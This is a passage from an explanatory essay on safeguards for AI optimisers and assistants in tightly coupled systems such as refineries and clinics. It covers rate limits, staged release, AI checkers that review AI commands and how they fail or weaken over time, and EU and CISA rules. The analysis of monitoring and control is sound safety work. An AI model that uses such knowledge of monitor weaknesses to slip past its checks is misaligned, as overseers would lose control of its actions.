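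A rate limit gives people more time to respond without requiring their attention. If the danger zone begins 15 degrees above the normal temperature, an optimiser that can raise the setting by one degree a minute could get there in 15 minutes, while one limited to a degree every ten minutes would need two and a half hours. The limit also delays good changes, so a useful move of six degrees would take an hour. It slows only the optimiser's commands, not a reaction that has begun heating itself, so the refinery still needs its emergency shutdown.

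Staged release suits the clinics better because they have many copies of the same system. If an update harmed one patient per 1,000 notes, a week's trial in 30 clinics would produce about 21 injuries, compared with 2,100 if every clinic had received it. If it harmed one patient per 100,000 notes, the same trial would have only a 19% chance of producing even one injury. A longer trial would find more faults, but it would also delay corrections that the other clinics need. CrowdStrike had skipped staged release for its attack files to avoid that kind of delay.

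Somebody also needs the authority to scale back a deployment. The analysis of the generic AI laboratory found that published documents name a person who can extend a deployment before an audit but nobody who can restrict one, though the companies may have such a person internally. A refinery should decide who has this authority before the optimiser starts, when nobody yet depends on the extra fuel.

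### When a safeguard adds danger

The table leaves out the remedy that engineers often try first, a backup or an extra protective device. Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Their example is the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, melting part of the core. The owners repaired the reactor and ran it again from 1970 to 1972, although Dulac and colleagues write that the accident disabled it permanently.

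Redundancy can cause failures in software too. Leveson describes an experimental NASA aircraft that carried two versions of its control software, so that one could compensate for errors in the other. All the software problems in the flight tests came from the code that managed the two versions, which was much more complex than the control software itself.

An AI checker that reviews an AI system's commands is a safeguard of this type. Whether it could backfire depends mainly on what happens when it blocks something by mistake. A blocked note waits until the doctor looks at it, but a blocked command to the hydrocracker may be the one that would have cooled the reactor. The English reactor is an example of what can happen when a computer leaves the settings unchanged at the wrong moment.

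Suppose that out of every million commands from the optimiser, 100 are dangerous and 1,000 are urgent corrections, and that blocking an urgent correction does as much harm as letting through a dangerous command. A checker that stops 90 of the 100 dangerous commands leaves ten. If it also wrongly blocks 2% of the urgent corrections, it adds 20 harmful events, for a total of 30 instead of 100. If it wrongly blocks 10%, the total is 110, which is worse than having no checker. This checker reduces harm only if it wrongly blocks fewer than 9% of urgent corrections. A refinery therefore needs the developer to report both the share of dangerous commands the checker catches and the share of urgent corrections it wrongly blocks.

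Adding a checker also creates work for people. Flehmig and colleagues warned that extra parts give the crew of their hydrogen system more to understand, and that the organisation would need new procedures and training. Extra checks worked well in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, but that team was writing programs and could safely wait for a correction.

Checkers can also weaken over time, so even a useful one may need retesting within months. The systems-thinking study points out that one policy team may set the agent's permissions, the review rules and the alarm thresholds. If that team is under pressure to work faster, it may relax all three together. A new model can also arrive overnight while the monitors still fit the old one.

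So an AI checker doesn't always repeat the mistake at Fermi. It is a good addition where a halt is safe and the checker's errors differ from those of the system it watches. Where a halt is dangerous, a narrow rule that engineers can test completely, such as refusing to raise the temperature when hydrogen is low, seems better. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues more broadly that AI developers rely on filters and guardrails when it would be better to design systems in which the hazard does not exist. For the optimiser, that would mean controllers that cannot accept a dangerous setting, whoever sends it.

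### What the rules measure

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems partly by use. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, policing and critical infrastructure, and the European Commission must review the list every year. The list is easy to apply, but a system's sector is a poor guide to how tightly coupled it is. The infrastructure entry covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but does not name oil refineries. The optimiser could still count as high-risk under another part of the Act if it were a safety component of regulated equipment. The note-taking assistant would probably fall outside Annex III as well, unless the clinics also used it for a listed purpose such as sorting emergency patients.

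The Act also requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system and stop it in a safe state. This requirement comes closest to addressing coupling, because it concerns whether anyone can stop a failure, but it sets no test of whether they could do so before harm occurred.

The Act considers scale for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind many products. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. A supplier with only the 3,000 clinics as customers would fall below that threshold, though the model its product uses might be far above it. Counting users makes sense for a fault that every user shares.

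Other criteria in the same annex are closer to Perrow's. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the Act, lists a model's autonomy and the tools it can use among the grounds for deciding that it poses a systemic risk. The Commission says in its published answers about AI agents that these two factors can be decisive. Both are relevant to coupling, but they describe the model, which may draft letters in one company and change valve settings in another.

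*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the only one of these documents that mentions coupling by name. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published it that December with partners including agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany and Britain. The guidance is for owners of critical infrastructure and covers AI connected to physical equipment. In a table of risks, it warns that unreliable AI may increase the danger of cascading failure "due to tighter coupling of actions". It lists complexity as a separate risk that makes faults harder to trace.

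Their advice would loosen the refinery in several ways. They want owners to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, to keep a way back to conventional automation or manual operation, and to consider whether a simpler technology would do. They recommend sending data out of the control network so the AI system needs no permanent connection into it. They say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for such equipment. Some of the advice concerns the slack that people provide, since operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run a plant by hand.

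The agencies' guidance is voluntary, and they do not explain how to measure coupling or set a level at which an owner should refuse to install an optimiser. An owner who followed the guidance would have to work out the available time for each fault. A refinery could run a drill in a simulator, switching the optimiser off without warning and timing how long the crew takes to bring the unit back to a steady state. If that takes 20 minutes and the reactor can reach its limit in 15, the owner has a reason to slow the optimiser down or leave it out.
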